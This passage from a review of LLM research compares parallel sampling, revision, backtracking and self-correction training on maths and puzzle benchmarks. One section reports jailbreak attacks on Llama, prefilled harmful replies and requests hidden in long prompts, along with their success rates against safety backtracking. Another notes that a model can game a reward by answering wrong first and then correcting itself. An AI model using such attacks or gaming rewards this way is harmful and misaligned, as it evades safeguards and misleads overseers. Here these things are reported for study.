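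Sharma and Chopra's figures make it possible to separate the sequence from the weighting in six cases, all with six chains. (The parallel AIME scores match those they give for 2024, so the table assumes that year.)

| Accuracy (%) | Parallel, plain vote | Parallel, weighted | Sequential, plain vote | Sequential, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME | 50.0 | 53.3 | 56.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME | 53.3 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
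| Qwen3-235B, AIME | 36.7 | 40.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Kimi-K2, AIME | 63.3 | 66.7 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, GPQA | 67.7 | 68.2 | 79.8 | 80.3 |
| Kimi-K2, GPQA | 72.2 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 74.8 |

When both methods use a plain vote, sequential revision adds 12 points on average, although one model accounts for most of that gain and another loses 3 points. Weighting the votes adds about 3 points to either method, so the sequence matters more. These figures are rough, since one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points and GPT-OSS-120B scores 66.7% in the main results but 56.7% in the voting comparison.

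But the sequence may have helped by letting the model finish its first attempt. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) found in *Don't Overthink it* that four open reasoning models averaged about 11,600 to 18,600 thinking tokens per answer on AIME 2025. A limit of 4,096 tokens per chain would cut most such answers short. Six parallel chains would then produce six unfinished attempts, whereas six sequential chains could extend one attempt to 24,576 tokens. This is a conjecture, because Sharma and Chopra used different models, some of which probably write less. It would explain why Qwen3-235B scored below the much smaller Qwen3-30B on AIME 2024 with six parallel chains (40.0% against 50.0%) but above it in sequence.

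With full thinking budgets, the result reverses. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, let Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and distilled DeepSeek models finish every attempt. Parallel sampling beat sequential revision at equal numbers of solutions, on both AIME 2025 and programming problems. They then tested three explanations:

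- The parallel method might win because it ends in a vote. Giving the sequential answers the same vote did not close the gap.
- The longer prompt might do the damage. Putting up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before a programming problem left accuracy about where it was, at 61% to 63%.
- Earlier answers might discourage the model from trying anything new. Sequential solutions did resemble one another more, and the models thought far less once they had an answer in front of them. On one AIME problem, Qwen3-14B's seventh and eighth solutions repeated the same faulty argument and the same wrong answer, 147 instead of 735.

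The third explanation has the best support. It also means the comparison was not quite even, because the sequential attempts used fewer thinking tokens. Still, the two papers are fairly consistent. Continuing an attempt is better than starting again if the model stopped too early, but once it has finished, a fresh attempt usually works better than reviewing the old one. Informative feedback can change this. When Gu and colleagues supplied the errors from hidden tests, sequential revision caught up for two of three models. *ReAPO* (2026) likewise found that retries after a verifier's feedback needed fewer samples than parallel attempts when the budget was large.

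In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared revision and voting directly on newer models, counting the cost of every call each method made. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 of 60 competition problems with one answer, 48 with one round of self-refinement and 50 with a vote among three answers. The average costs were 5.1, 9.6 and 14.4 cents per problem, so revision and voting gained about the same number of problems for each extra cent. The first answer to one of the two problems gained by revision was empty, so revision corrected only one wrong answer.

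Voting isn't always possible, though. An agent that sends a message or deletes a file has changed its environment, so it can't discard that attempt and try again. Revision did no better in this setting. When Yang and colleagues had Flash review its own work every two steps on 160 app workflows, the number it completed fell from 78 to 55.

### Writing a new answer from several old ones

A model can also combine parallel sampling with revision by reading several independent answers and writing a new one. Unlike a vote, this method can return an answer that none of the samples contained.

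*Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) gives an example from AIME 2024, which asks for the number of triples of nonnegative integers (a, b, c) that add up to 300 and satisfy a second, longer equation. Three workers answered 2, 100 and 200, all wrong. But the first had simplified the equation correctly, and the second had found that it reduces to (a − 100)(b − 100)(c − 100) = 0. So one of the numbers must be 100, and the other two add up to 200, which they can do in 201 ways. That gives 3 × 201 = 603 triples, minus 2 because (100, 100, 100) is counted three times. The synthesis returned the right answer, 601.

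*Learning to Refine* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a model gains by writing a new answer after reading four of its earlier ones, compared with taking a vote among them. Without further training, Qwen2.5 7B gained nothing on average across five mathematics tests. The researchers then trained it on a stronger model's solutions, half written from the question alone and half written after reading four of the small model's attempts. The trained model scored 64.3% with one answer, 70.5% with a vote among four and 73.6% with rewriting. Since rewriting takes a fifth call, they also ran a vote among five, which scored 71.1%. Voting therefore accounts for 6.8 of the 9.3 points gained over a single answer, and rewriting for the other 2.5.

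On AIME 2024, when all four samples were wrong, the trained model still found the right answer 5.9% of the time. That looks like repair, but the model might have done as well by ignoring the samples. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) ran the missing control, in which the model solves the question again without seeing any earlier attempt:

| Right answers among the four samples | Rewriting (%) | Vote (%) | Fresh attempt (%) |
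|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 0 | 27.7 |
| One | 67.2 | 15.6 | – |
| Two or more | 88.7 | 96.0 | about 60 |

When every sample was wrong, the model scored 12 points lower after reading them than when it started afresh. So a correct answer after reading only wrong samples is weak evidence that the model combined their good parts, even if it sometimes does.

Synthesising a new answer from several samples is much more useful when one sample is right but the others outvote it. *PoTRE* (2026) reports that synthesis recovered the right answer in 22% to 41% of such cases. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) found that synthesis from eight answers disagreed with the majority on only 5% to 7% of questions, but was right in more than 80% of those disagreements. On about 1% of questions, it gave a right answer when all eight were wrong. Most of the advantage over voting seems to come from recognising a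 right answer that is already among the samples. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train models to do this.

Without such training, the advantage can be small. Yang and colleagues had each of five models read three of its own answers and pick one. On the same sets of mathematics answers, this method was right in 186 of 292 cases and a plain vote in 182, a difference that chance could easily explain. The vote also cost 12% to 21% less.

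### What a study must control for

Before crediting a gain to error repair, a study has to rule out the simpler explanations. It should:

1. Give the first attempt the same instructions, tools and room to finish as the revision, and keep the known answer out of the loop.
2. Include a fresh attempt under the same conditions as the revision.
3. Include a vote at matched compute, counting every call and every token read or written. The vote needs at least three answers. As Yang and colleagues point out, two answers either agree or tie, so a vote between them can't improve on the first.
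4. Choose the final answer in the same way on both sides. If revision gets a weighted vote, parallel sampling should get one too.
5. Count missing answers separately from wrong ones. Ferreira and colleagues first measured debate at 1.8 points below voting, but long transcripts had left some models no room to answer. After they enlarged the context window, the gap was 0.1.
6. Test whether the content of the feedback matters. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, compared debate with two controls. In one, agents revised without seeing anyone else's work, and in the other they read reasoning about unrelated problems. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as solitary revision and was no more accurate.
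7. Report the correction and error introduction rates for the revision, the fresh attempt and the vote, on enough questions to tell them apart.
8. Check that the model changed the step that was wrong. A revision can pass every other test on this list by solving the problem a different way, so the clearest evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers know where the error is.

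## How is a model taught to backtrack, and when does that beat starting again?

Starting again throws away the whole solution, even if only one step was wrong. Backtracking keeps the steps before the mistake, which should save work if the model can tell where it went wrong. Researchers have mostly tested this on puzzles, because a program can find every dead end in a puzzle and generate as many training examples as needed.

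### Depth-first search on one puzzle

Countdown is a puzzle in which the player combines numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. Suppose the player must make 24 using 2, 3, 5 and 7 exactly once each. Every move replaces two numbers with one result, so three moves leave a single number. The player has six pairs to choose from at first, then three, then one, and four operations each time, which gives (6 × 4) × (3 × 4) × (1 × 4) = 1,152 possible sequences.

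*Depth-first search* follows one sequence to its end before trying another. Suppose the goal is to make 24 from 2, 3, 5 and 7, and the search starts with 7 + 5 = 12, which leaves 2, 3 and 12. Then 12 × 2 = 24 reaches the target but leaves the 3 unused, and combining 3 with 24 gives 27, 21, 72 or 8. The search goes back one move and tries something else with 2, 3 and 12, such as 12 × 3 = 36, but no combination of those numbers makes 24. The search returns to the start only after exhausting that branch, then tries 7 × 3 = 21, followed by 21 + 5 = 26 and 26 − 2 = 24.

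A program can write this search out as text (shortened here):

```
Target 24. Numbers: 2, 3, 5, 7
Try 7 + 5 = 12.   Left: 2, 3, 12
Try 12 × 2 = 24.  Left: 3, 24
Try 24 + 3 = 27.  Not the target
Try 24 − 3 = 21.  Not the target
...
Go back to: 2, 3, 5, 7
Try 7 × 3 = 21.   Left: 2, 5, 21
Try 21 + 5 = 26.  Left: 2, 26
Try 26 − 2 = 24.  Target reached
```

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a 250-million-parameter model on 500,000 texts of this kind. The programs that generated the texts used 12 search strategies, guided by rough scoring rules. One rule adds up the remaining numbers and measures how far the sum is from the target. It ranks 7 × 3 above 7 + 5 because 2 + 5 + 21 is 4 away from 24, while 2 + 3 + 12 is 7 away. Such rules can discard the only route to a solution, and just 57% of the searches succeeded.

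A second model learned from the same puzzles but saw only direct solutions, with no dead ends. On new puzzles, the search model solved 51.3% and the direct model 25.7%, even though the search model had seen fewer correct solutions. But the search model could write up to 4,096 tokens per puzzle, while the direct model made one short attempt. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to search from text, but it doesn't show that searching is a better use of compute than starting again. After more training that rewarded success, the search models solved about 36% of a set of puzzles that the original programs had failed to solve, so they were doing more than copying those programs.

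### A signal to go back

Stream of Search keeps dead ends in the text. In *Step Back to Leap Forward*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to write a special marker when they reach a dead end, and used outside software to delete the last step. They call this *self-backtracking*.

Half of the training examples are complete solutions. The other half stop at a mistake, which may be a fruitless move, a miscalculation or a broken rule. For the puzzle above, such an example could contain the sound step 7 × 3 = 21, the wrong step 21 − 5 = 16 and then the marker. If x is the puzzle, s the sound steps and w the wrong step, training minimises

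−log p(s | x) − log p(marker | x, s, w)

The formula leaves out the term for w, because including it would teach the model to make the mistake.

To solve a new puzzle, the software runs a search with two settings, N for its breadth and b for the number of times it may go back:

1. It samples N continuations from the model and keeps those without the marker as candidates.
2. It takes √N of the continuations that have the marker, deletes the last step of each and samples again. It does this b times.
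3. It returns the candidate whose tokens the model considers most probable on average.

With N = 32 and b = 1, Llama 3.2 1B solved 73.8% of puzzles with new targets, compared with 28.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on solutions, which is the reported gain of more than 40 points. But the model already reached 72.1% with b = 0, when the software never backtracks and only drops the attempts that end in the marker. Across two Llama models and two test sets, backtracking added only 0.6 to 2.9 points. On 30-by-30 mazes with N = 8, it raised accuracy from 91.8% to 91.9% and more than doubled the number of tokens. The marker therefore seems to help mainly as a built-in verifier for parallel attempts.

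In a final stage, the software searches for solutions to the training puzzles and keeps the correct ones, and the model learns to write them in a single pass. After three rounds, Yang and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 79.6% with 34 tokens per answer, compared with 72.8% and 355 tokens for the search itself (N = 16, b = 1). The most accurate version of the model therefore answers without searching. Backtracking still contributed, since training on solutions found with b = 1 worked better than training on those found with b = 0.

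### Search against fresh attempts at equal cost

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, ran the comparison missing from Stream of Search. They trained small models from scratch, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku. The Sudoku boards were hard, with about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. For each game, a backtracking model learned from complete depth-first searches, and a direct model learned from the same searches cut down to the correct path. In the test, the backtracking model wrote one long search, while the direct model wrote n separate solutions and was counted as solving the puzzle if any of them was right.

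They matched the two methods by arithmetic operations rather than tokens, because a token late in a long text costs more than an early one. Their estimate for a text of T tokens is

cost = L × (kT + dT(T + 1)/2)

where L is the number of layers in the model, d is its width and k is a fixed cost per token and layer. The last term grows with the square of the length, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. By this formula, one search of 4,096 tokens costs the Countdown model as much as about 45 direct solutions of 128 tokens, although it is only 32 times as long.

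With the same amount of compute, backtracking consistently did worse than fresh attempts on Countdown and better on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues give two reasons for the Countdown result.

The first is that the backtracking model copied a poor search. It tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles where the program that wrote its training data made many, whereas the direct model solved most of its puzzles within ten attempts. Making the backtracking model larger, up to 144 million parameters, did not help on Countdown, where the program solved only 57% of the puzzles. Larger backtracking models did improve on Sudoku, where the program solved nearly all the boards. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies helped on Countdown, but not enough to overtake the direct model.

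The second is that the training text included every step, so the model never learned to do any of them without writing them out. To test this, Qin and colleagues trained another model on searches that left out the last step before each dead end. In the example, such a model would have to recognize that 3 and 24 cannot make 24, without writing out the failed sums. This model solved 124 of 200 puzzles, compared with 102 for the original, and roughly matched the direct model. They say that it solved everything the original did and more, but by their own counts, the original solved 19 puzzles that it did not.

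The difference between the games probably comes from search depth. A Countdown solution has three moves, while a hard Sudoku board has 50 to 60 empty cells. In one of the Sudoku training examples, the solver guesses three cells in turn, finds that both options for the third fail, and goes back to change the second, keeping the first guess, which was right. A fresh attempt would have to get all three right. If every guess had two options, a random attempt would succeed one time in 8 with three guesses, but only about one time in a million with twenty.

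Keeping earlier guesses saves work only if bad ones are detected quickly. A wrong Sudoku digit often leaves another cell with no possible value. In Countdown, a wrong first move like 7 + 5 can look fine for a long time, so depth-first search may try up to 48 endings before abandoning it, while a fresh attempt abandons it after one. Qin and colleagues tested the effect of depth by joining two Countdown puzzles into one. This narrowed the direct model's lead and sometimes reversed it. Filling in ten more cells of each Sudoku board reduced the larger backtracking model's lead, but the result for a smaller one was unclear.

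The direct model's score also depended on an exact checker, because a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was right. That is reasonable for Countdown, where checking an answer takes a few sums, but on a question without such a check the model would have to choose among its answers. When the researchers used a vote instead, accuracy fell to about that of a single attempt, partly because a puzzle can have several correct solutions, which split the vote.

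Reinforcement learning changed the two Countdown models differently. Qin and colleagues used GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score better than the group's average. With its full budget, the backtracking model rose from 51% to nearly 70%, well above the accuracy of the program it had learned from, and its searches no longer resembled that program's. After training, the direct model solved about 42% of the puzzles on the first attempt, including many it had previously solved only in some of 64 attempts. But its attempts became so alike that extra ones added little.

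Sudoku doesn't always favour backtracking, either. *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025) describes models that guess the value of a cell, let simple rules fill in what follows, and start over if the guess doesn't lead to a solution. With the best training objective, they needed a median of 1.5 guesses. A model that guesses well can therefore need only a shallow search, even on a board with many empty cells.

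On programming tasks, *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared one long attempt by a reasoning model with eight short attempts by its non-reasoning counterpart, using public tests to choose among the eight. The long attempt scored 1.3 points higher on one test set and 1.3 points lower on another. On a third, the two methods were almost equal, but the short attempts took less than half the time. These results suggest that the better method depends on the task, but the evidence is indirect because long reasoning involves more than backtracking.

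### How much backtracking to show

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, varied the number of backtracks in the training examples. In each example, the solver takes a wrong branch a set number of times, returns to the last correct step each time and ends with the right answer. Every model was fine-tuned on these examples and then trained with reinforcement learning.

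| Accuracy (%) | No backtracks | One | Two (Sudoku: five) | Three (Sudoku: ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, Qwen2.5 3B | 38.9 | 69.7 | 60.8 | 32.4 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5 7B | 38.6 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| Countdown, Llama 3.2 3B | 37.6 | 63.0 | 48.2 | 44.4 |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5 3B | 14.4 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 0.0 |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5 7B | 11.8 | 20.8 | 32.1 | 28.0 |
| Sudoku, Llama 3.2 3B | 9.6 | 23.4 | 25.2 | 26.9 |

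On Arc-1D, an easier puzzle that involves finding the rule that turns one row of cells into another, all three models did best with no backtracks. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need more backtracks. The Countdown result is the most reliable because one backtrack was best for every model. The Sudoku pattern is noisier, and the two scores of zero suggest that training sometimes collapsed. Each model also gave only one answer per puzzle, which puts models trained without backtracks at a disadvantage. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, the direct model outperformed the backtracking model only when it had several attempts.

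Backtracking can also help a model that does it badly. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) reports that training with failures and recoveries, rather than correct solutions alone, raised the success rate on Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks, from 29.4% to 50.4%. The trained model backtracked 4.5 times per problem on average, but only 14.4% of these backtracks were graded "perfect".

The record of the search may be one reason for poor returns. Whether to go back should depend only on the current position. With 3 and 24 left, for example, the target is out of reach however the player got there. But Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, found that the route influenced the decisions of models trained on full search records. The facts about the current position were also scattered through the record, which made them hard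 to retrieve. This might help explain why the longest searches in Qin and colleagues' experiment gained so little.

### Finding the wrong step in ordinary problems

Outside puzzles, no program marks the dead ends, so the model has to find its own mistake. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* tests Thought-ICS, a way to do this without extra training. The model writes one step at a time, and the software numbers the steps. If a verifier rejects the answer, the model names the first wrong step. The software then deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from the remaining steps.

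In one physics problem, the model first marked step 10 as the mistake, but rewriting the solution from there led to the same wrong answer. In the next round it marked step 6, where the mistake actually was, and its new solution was right.

The researchers tried Thought-ICS on eight open models, with either an oracle label or the model itself as the verifier. Simple averages over the five tests with complete results separate the parts of the gain:

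| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One ordinary chain of thought | 40.6 |
| Vote among ten answers | 48.3 |
| One attempt in numbered steps | 48.5 |
| Numbered steps, then backtracking after the model's own check | 49.6 |
| Numbered steps, then backtracking after an oracle's check | 67.3 |

Writing in numbered steps added about 8 points before any backtracking, and raised the largest model from 24% to 65% on AIME problems. Some of the gain may come from having more room to reason, since the ordinary chain of thought was limited to 2,048 tokens while the stepwise version could run to 100 steps. Backtracking then added about 19 points with the oracle and only 1 without it.

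The 19 points include the benefit of repeated tries, as in the early experiments with oracle labels. On GPQA, the oracle version raised Llama 3.2 3B from 20% to 63%, but three random guesses per question would reach 58%. The experiment had no control in which the model started again from scratch each time the oracle rejected its answer.

Some direct evidence suggests that the models could locate their errors. Three stronger models judged where each solution first went wrong, and the tested model went back at least that far in 63% of cases. The figure was only 42% when models had to quote the faulty passage from an ordinary chain of thought. New solutions were also right more often when the model had gone back far enough. But a model that always returned to step 1 would score 100% on this measure, and the further back a model goes, the more its attempt resembles a fresh one. In one worked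 example, about a table tennis tournament, the model succeeded only after the software had deleted every step. However, the larger models often named exactly the same step as the judges, which is harder to explain by a tendency to go far back.

Without an oracle, the method's weak point is deciding whether to backtrack. When the models checked their own answers, the loop made 10.9% of the right answers wrong and corrected 6.2% of the wrong ones. Most of the harm occurred when the model rejected an answer but could not find a wrong step, or when it ran out of rounds. The final version restores the first answer in both cases, which turned the loss into the small gain shown in the table.

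### Discarding an unsafe reply

Backtracking has also been used in safety training. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) taught models to write a reset marker when a reply turned harmful and then begin a new reply. The user sees only the text after the marker.

Training had two stages. In the first, the model saw the beginning of an unsafe reply and learned to continue with the reset marker and a safe answer, without learning to write the unsafe part. After this stage, Llama 3 8B reset in only 0.2% of the safety tests. In the second, the model was trained on pairs of replies to reset after unsafe text but not after safe text. It then reset in about half of the tests, sometimes needlessly, and 1.5% of its replies were unsafe, compared with 5.2% for a model that had the same training without resets.

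Here backtracking beat starting again. When replies were sampled at random, one reply from the model with resets gave better results than the safer of two replies from the ordinary model. An attack that writes the beginning of a harmful reply for the model succeeded 85% of the time against ordinary Llama and 2.6% of the time against the version with resets. Another attack, which disguises the request in a long prompt, still succeeded against that version 37% of the time. Zhang and colleagues expected backtracking to be harder to apply to reasoning errors, because unsafe text is often easy to recognise once written and a faulty argument may not be.

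Later methods avoid discarding the whole reply. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) lets the model return to any earlier point and replace only the harmful passage, which matters when one bad sentence follows several good pages. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model writes the type of violation, then a marker for how far to go back. *Self-ReSET* (2026) extends the approach to reasoning models, which learn to recover from unsafe steps in their own chain of thought before they answer.

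## Why do examples of corrected mistakes teach so little, and what does reinforcement learning change?

Many of the puzzle models learned from texts in which a mistake was followed by its correction. Researchers apply the same method to ordinary questions by collecting wrong answers, pairing each with a right one, and training the model to imitate the corrections, which is a form of *supervised fine-tuning*. This tends to fail in one of two ways. The model may learn to fix the mistakes in its training examples but not the ones it makes itself. This is a case of *distribution shift*, in which the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. Or the model may stop changing its answers, which is called *behaviour collapse*.

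### Two ways to build the examples

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) observed both failures in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve competition problems from the MATH dataset, then told it that its solution might contain an error and asked for a correction. They used the results to build two kinds of training data. STaR keeps only the cases in which the model turned a wrong answer into a right one. Paired fine-tuning matches a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem and presents the right one as a revision, so it doesn't need the model to have revised anything successfully.

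Kumar and colleagues report each kind of change as a share of all 500 test problems. The table shows these shares converted into the correction rate c and the error introduction rate e. The last row shows SCoRe, their method.

| Training | First answer (%) | Second answer (%) | Change | c | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | −14.2 | 12.1% | 35.4% |
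| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | +0.4 | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Paired | 52.4 | 54.2 | +1.8 | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Paired, with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Training on STaR's examples made revision more harmful. They all changed a wrong answer into a right one, so they never showed the model when to keep an answer. Adding examples in which both the first and revised answers were right cut the error introduction rate from 35% to 4%, but halved the correction rate. Training on paired examples alone gained 1.8 points, or nine problems, almost entirely because the model spoiled fewer right answers. When examples with two right answers were added to the paired data, the model stopped correcting wrong answers or spoiling right ones.

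To test for distribution shift, Kumar and colleagues saved a set of first answers from the original model and had the paired model revise them at intervals during training. The paired model became better at correcting these old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. Training changes a model's mistakes, so even examples built from its own answers become outdated.

The programming results show the same problem. Paired fine-tuning raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing faulty programs written by PaLM 2 from 47.3% to 59.8%, nearly as high as SCoRe's 60.6%. But when the fine-tuned model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

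### How SCoRe trains revision

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The training is *on-policy* if the answers come from the current version of the model, so the mistakes in them are ones it still makes. This deals with distribution shift but not with collapse. If the reward depends on the second answer being right, a model earns the same reward for fixing a mistake as for solving the problem the first time and copying the answer. With ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts, both answers improved but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing most of its answers.

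SCoRe tries to prevent this in two stages. Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 if the first or second answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first stage maximises the average of

r₂ − β × KL(current first answers ‖ original first answers)

The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero if they are the same. A large β therefore keeps the model's first answers close to the original model's. The model can then increase its reward only by improving its second answer.

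The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress, α(r₂ − r₁). Kumar and colleagues recommend a value of α above 1. With α = 2, and leaving out a small remaining KL penalty, the rewards are:

| First → second answer | r₁ + r₂ | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong → right | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

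SCoRe's bonus lowers the reward for changing a right answer to a wrong one and makes a correction score higher than two right answers. If training credits the first answer with the rewards that follow it, the model would therefore get the highest reward by answering wrong first and then correcting itself. This doesn't seem to have happened with SCoRe, since its first answers became more accurate, but it did happen with a later method.

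### Where the 15.6 points come from

SCoRe's best-known result is a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction on MATH. Revising lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points and raised SCoRe's by 4.4, so most of the improvement comes from removing a loss that anyone could have avoided by not asking the original model to revise. The original model repaired 23 wrong answers and spoiled 79 right ones, while SCoRe repaired 29 and spoiled 7. Of the 78-problem improvement, 72 come from spoiling fewer right answers and only 6 from repairing more wrong ones. This count slightly understates the progress in repair, because SCoRe had fewer wrong answers left to fix.

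SCoRe is more usefully compared with a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer only once. That model scored 61.8%, 2.6 points below SCoRe's second answer, but SCoRe had to write two answers. Without the first stage, SCoRe reached 61.4%, and without the bonus, 62.6%. The test had 500 problems, so differences of this size could partly be chance.

SCoRe fixed more wrong answers on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The gain from revision rose from 3.0 to 12.2 points. The share of problems the model corrected rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, while the share it changed from right to wrong fell from 4.9% to 3.0%. The model saw no test results before revising.

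Kumar and colleagues also compared revision with voting alone, using 32 solutions per problem for each method. A vote among independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 answers, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5. Revising used more tokens, however, because the model had to read each first answer. The comparison also lacks a vote among 32 answers from the model trained to answer only once. Gu and colleagues later found that parallel sampling did better than revision, but they tested reasoning models, which had probably done much of their checking before giving a first answer.

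SCoRe's gain from revision seems easier to reproduce than the advantage of its two-stage training over ordinary two-attempt reinforcement learning. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) wrote their own version of SCoRe for *PAG* because the original code was not public. On MATH problems, revision raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 1.5B from 61.9% to 63.9% with SCoRe, and from 62.1% to 64.0% with the ordinary method. With Llama 3 8B, final accuracy was 35.2% for SCoRe and 35.4% for the ordinary method. With a larger Qwen model, SCoRe finished half a point ahead on average across four tests. Models trained with SCoRe continued to change their answers more often, but this barely affected final accuracy.

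### Planted errors that match the real ones

If the examples teach little because they contain the wrong mistakes, choosing better mistakes might solve the problem. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested this on four-digit multiplication and 4-by-4 Sudoku, using three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model only on correct solutions and another on a mixture in which a fifth of the solutions contained one to four planted errors.

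For example, a correct solution to 1234 × 5678 includes the step 9872 + 86380 = 96252. A planted carrying error changes the sum to 106252, and the text continues with "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct sum. As in self-backtracking, the model did not train on writing the wrong step.

Wu and colleagues based the planted errors on real mistakes by such models. To check how closely the two matched in multiplication, they took 100 solutions containing a real error, cut each off just before the error, and generated 10,000 planted errors at that point. For each of the three models, more than 95% of the solutions had at least one planted error identical to the real one.

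Even so, the planted errors improved multiplication accuracy by less than 5 points. On Sudoku, two models gained about 10 points and the third gained nothing. The researchers then had the models continue partial solutions that ended in either a planted or a real error. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of planted errors but only 8% of real ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of planted errors but only 20% of real ones. Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of real multiplication errors, but it corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of planted ones. When it failed to correct one of these real errors, it repeated the same wrong result a quarter of the time.

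A planted error may be easy for a model to recognise because it differs from what the model would have written at that point. Comparing a step with the model's own prediction doesn't help it catch a real error, which is often exactly what it would have written. The program also planted errors at random places, whereas real errors depend on which steps are hard for the model. The examples can therefore cover nearly every kind of error without showing the model its own errors where it makes them.

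These results support on-policy training only indirectly, because Wu and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning on the two tasks. The "real" errors came from the copy trained on correct solutions, not from the copy that had to recognise those errors. Recognition fell furthest on Sudoku, but the researchers checked the match between planted and real errors only for multiplication. Larger models or more varied problems might give a different result.

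Training on planted errors can help when they form a large part of a model's training from the start. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on school-level problems written by a program. A typical mistake was to start calculating a quantity before the others it depended on. Models trained on such mistakes, each immediately corrected, solved more new problems than models trained on the same amount of error-free text. This held even when about half the solution steps had a planted error, and the models still made few errors of their own.

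Adding the skill later was harder. Accuracy hardly rose when Ye and colleagues adjusted only a small number of weights in a model trained on error-free text, though retraining the whole model on enough examples worked. Even in this setting, real errors were harder to detect. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity could determine with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to be calculated, but only with about 60% accuracy when the model had just made a mistake.

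### Using the model's own errors without reinforcement learning

On-policy training and reinforcement learning usually go together, but they can be separated. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model compare its failed solution with a reference solution, find the first wrong step and write a replacement. They then fine-tuned the model on the steps before the error, followed by the replacement.

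They checked the replacements on 334 problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts:

| Where the model continued from | Right answers (%) | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.10 | 40 |
| The sound steps, with the mistake deleted | 0.07 | 31 |
| The sound steps and the mistake | 0.07 | 29 |
| The sound steps and a replacement | 1.56 | 80 |
| The same, but written without the reference solution | 0.17 | 47 |

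Deleting the mistake did not help, presumably because the model tended to go wrong again. Replacing it helped, but most of the benefit disappeared when the model had to write the replacement without the reference solution. After fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, accuracy rose by nearly 14 points on a test of olympiad-level problems. But the training texts leave out the mistake, so the model learns to avoid it rather than to notice it and go back.

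*On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reference solution with a majority vote among the model's own answers. The model learns from the answers that disagreed with the vote. In thinking mode, this method scored 0.7 and 1.1 points higher than GRPO on two model sizes, although GRPO had access to the correct answers. Some of the gain from training on one's own errors can therefore come from teaching the model to give the answer it would reach by majority vote.

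### Later methods and the answers they spoil

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R*, combine both kinds of training. They first fine-tune a model on three to five thousand examples in which its own failed attempts, each followed by a check, lead to a right answer. Reinforcement learning then rewards either the final answer alone or each attempt and check separately. They report both rates, which makes it possible to work out the highest first accuracy at which revision still helps:

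| Model and training | c | e | Revision helps below an accuracy of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B, fine-tuned | 20.0% | 8.4% | 70% |
| Qwen2 7B, with final-answer rewards | 19.6% | 3.9% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, fine-tuned | 6.5% | 2.0% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, with final-answer rewards | 13.6% | 1.0% | 93% |

Reinforcement learning halved the harm for Qwen2 without increasing the share of errors repaired. For the mathematical model, it reduced the harm and increased the share of errors repaired. But on a test of formal logic, a kind of problem absent from the training data, the share of wrong answers that the model recognised as wrong fell from 32% to 29%.

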